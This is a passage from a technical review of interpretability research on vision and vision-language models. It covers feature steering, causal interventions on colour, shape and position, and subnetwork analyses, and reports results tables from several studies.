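Other interventions have targeted position. Assouel and colleagues, for example, swapped the position signals of two objects. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* swapped the vectors for the left and right sides of an image while keeping the colours in place. The model's answer changed immediately when the swap included the background around the objects. Editing only an object's own patches may therefore miss part of what the model uses.

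Colour can be hard to edit in an image embedding. In *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision–Language Models*, Teker, Xiao and colleagues (2026) gave CLIP images of colour words printed in conflicting colours, such as "red" in blue ink. CLIP identified the word 97.8% of the time and the ink colour about 20% of the time. With scrambled letters instead of a colour word, it identified the ink colour about 78% of the time, so it could detect the colour when no word competed with it. Moving the image embedding along a word direction reliably changed CLIP's choice of caption, but moving it along a colour direction was far less effective.

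Teker and colleagues edited the final embedding, so their result concerns how CLIP matches images with captions, not how its later layers use colour. It still shows that some attributes can influence a model's output much more than others, which a single R² for all attributes would not show.

Interventions on SAE features have had mixed success. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (Joseph, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) found that only 10% to 15% of CLIP's neurons and SAE features could steer its output. Suppressing selected features improved results on CelebA and Waterbirds, and made CLIP harder to mislead with text written on an image. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) steered the answers of LLaVA, which uses CLIP's image encoder to process images, by changing SAE features in that encoder. Some features clearly affect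 behaviour, but a feature that helps reconstruct a vector doesn't necessarily do so.

*Fisher-IRG* (2026) included a control that many studies lack. The researchers found a subspace meant to carry an image's meaning, then replaced either the part of a vector inside that subspace or the part outside it with the corresponding part from another image. When the other image differed in meaning, replacing the part inside the subspace had the larger effect in all nine vision conditions. This supports the claim that the network uses the subspace, but it doesn't separate one concept, such as colour, from another.

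In vision-language models, the strength of a concept can also depend on the prompt. *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that prompts about shape strengthened the shape component of an object's visual vectors and barely affected the colour component. Prompts about colour did the reverse. A decomposition that always gives each concept a coefficient of 1 would miss this change.

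### Looking for separate parts of the computation

In *Break It Down*, Lepori and colleagues looked for divisions in a network's weights instead of its embeddings. In each task, the network saw four images and had to find the one that broke a rule with two conditions. In one task, one shape had to be inside another, and the two had to touch. Two other tasks each paired one of these conditions with a condition on the number of shapes.

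The researchers trained each network until it was nearly always right and then froze its weights. They tested each condition in three steps:

1. Find a subnetwork that can judge one condition, such as "inside", while ignoring the other. To do this, they multiplied each weight by an adjustable number between 0 and 1, and training gradually pushed these numbers to 0 or 1. A penalty encouraged it to keep few weights.
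2. Test the subnetwork on images that break only the "inside" condition and on images that break only the "contact" condition. It should do better on the first kind.
3. Remove the subnetwork and test the remaining weights. They should now do worse on "inside" than on "contact".

If the network had learned only a template for the whole rule, removing the subnetwork should affect both conditions equally. The table gives the number of conditions with a difference significant at the 5% level. The language model, BERT-Small, did similar tasks on grammatical agreement.

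| Network | Conditions tested | Significant difference within the subnetwork | Significant difference after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 (images) | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| Wide ResNet50 (images) | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| BERT-Small (text) | 4 | 4 | 3 |

Finding a subnetwork is weak evidence by itself, because choosing which of millions of weights to keep is a form of training. Lepori and colleagues also found suitable subnetworks in networks with random weights. Removing these subnetworks from a random ResNet50 reduced accuracy to chance on every task, so the removal test is more informative.

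By that test, ResNet50 handled "inside" and "number" separately when a rule combined them. When a rule combined "contact" and "number", only "contact" passed, and when a rule combined "inside" and "contact", neither did. Trained networks differed significantly from random ones only for the three conditions that passed.

However, the comparison with random networks may unduly favour the trained ones. For each trained network, Lepori and colleagues chose the search settings that produced the largest difference after removal, then used the same settings on the random networks.

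They also describe the "contact" subnetwork in ResNet50 as small and the processing of "number" as more diffuse, but their weight counts don't clearly support this. In two of the three networks trained on that task, the "contact" subnetworks had 6 to 8 million weights, while those for "number" had fewer than 0.7 million. A subnetwork's size may depend partly on which layers the search covered.

Pretraining made the division more consistent in BERT-Small but had no clear effect in ResNet50. This may be due to the pretraining data rather than a difference between language and vision, since BERT-Small was pretrained on general text and ResNet50 only on images from the three tasks.

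Vision transformers are missing from these results because none learned the tasks well enough. The best reached 86% on one task and no more than 54% on the others. CLIP and DINOv2 often use this architecture, so we can't tell from the study whether their computations are divided in this way. Lepori and colleagues also had to specify the conditions in advance and left open how such a division relates to compositional generalisation.

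Lepori and colleagues addressed part of this gap in *Beyond the Doors of Perception*, where pretraining let vision transformers learn the tasks. In the first half of the fine-tuned CLIP model, attention mostly linked patches of the same object. In later layers, it linked different objects, and then objects and the background. DINOv2 had similar stages, while the original DINO mixed within-object and between-object processing throughout. The stages in CLIP and DINOv2 separate describing objects from comparing them, rather than colour from shape.

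The researchers also tried to create these properties in transformers trained from scratch. They added one training objective that encouraged the network to store colour and shape in separate halves of its vectors, and another that encouraged separate stages of attention. They trained on only 32 of the 256 combinations of colour and shape.

| Extra objective | Accuracy, familiar combinations | Accuracy, unfamiliar combinations |
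|---|---|---|
| None | 76.5% | 76.0% |
| Separate colour and shape | 94.6% | 86.1% |
| Separate stages | 93.9% | 92.3% |

This is stronger evidence than a correlation between models, because the researchers changed the training objective and kept the task the same. But separating colour and shape helped more with familiar combinations than with unfamiliar ones. The objective that separated them also gave the network colour and shape labels, which could have helped even without the separation. Encouraging separate stages worked better on unfamiliar combinations, and it didn't require separate halves for colour and shape.

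On the harder task with two pairs of objects, neither objective alone raised accuracy on new images above 55%. Trained with both, the network reached 94.1% on familiar combinations and 77.4% on unfamiliar ones.
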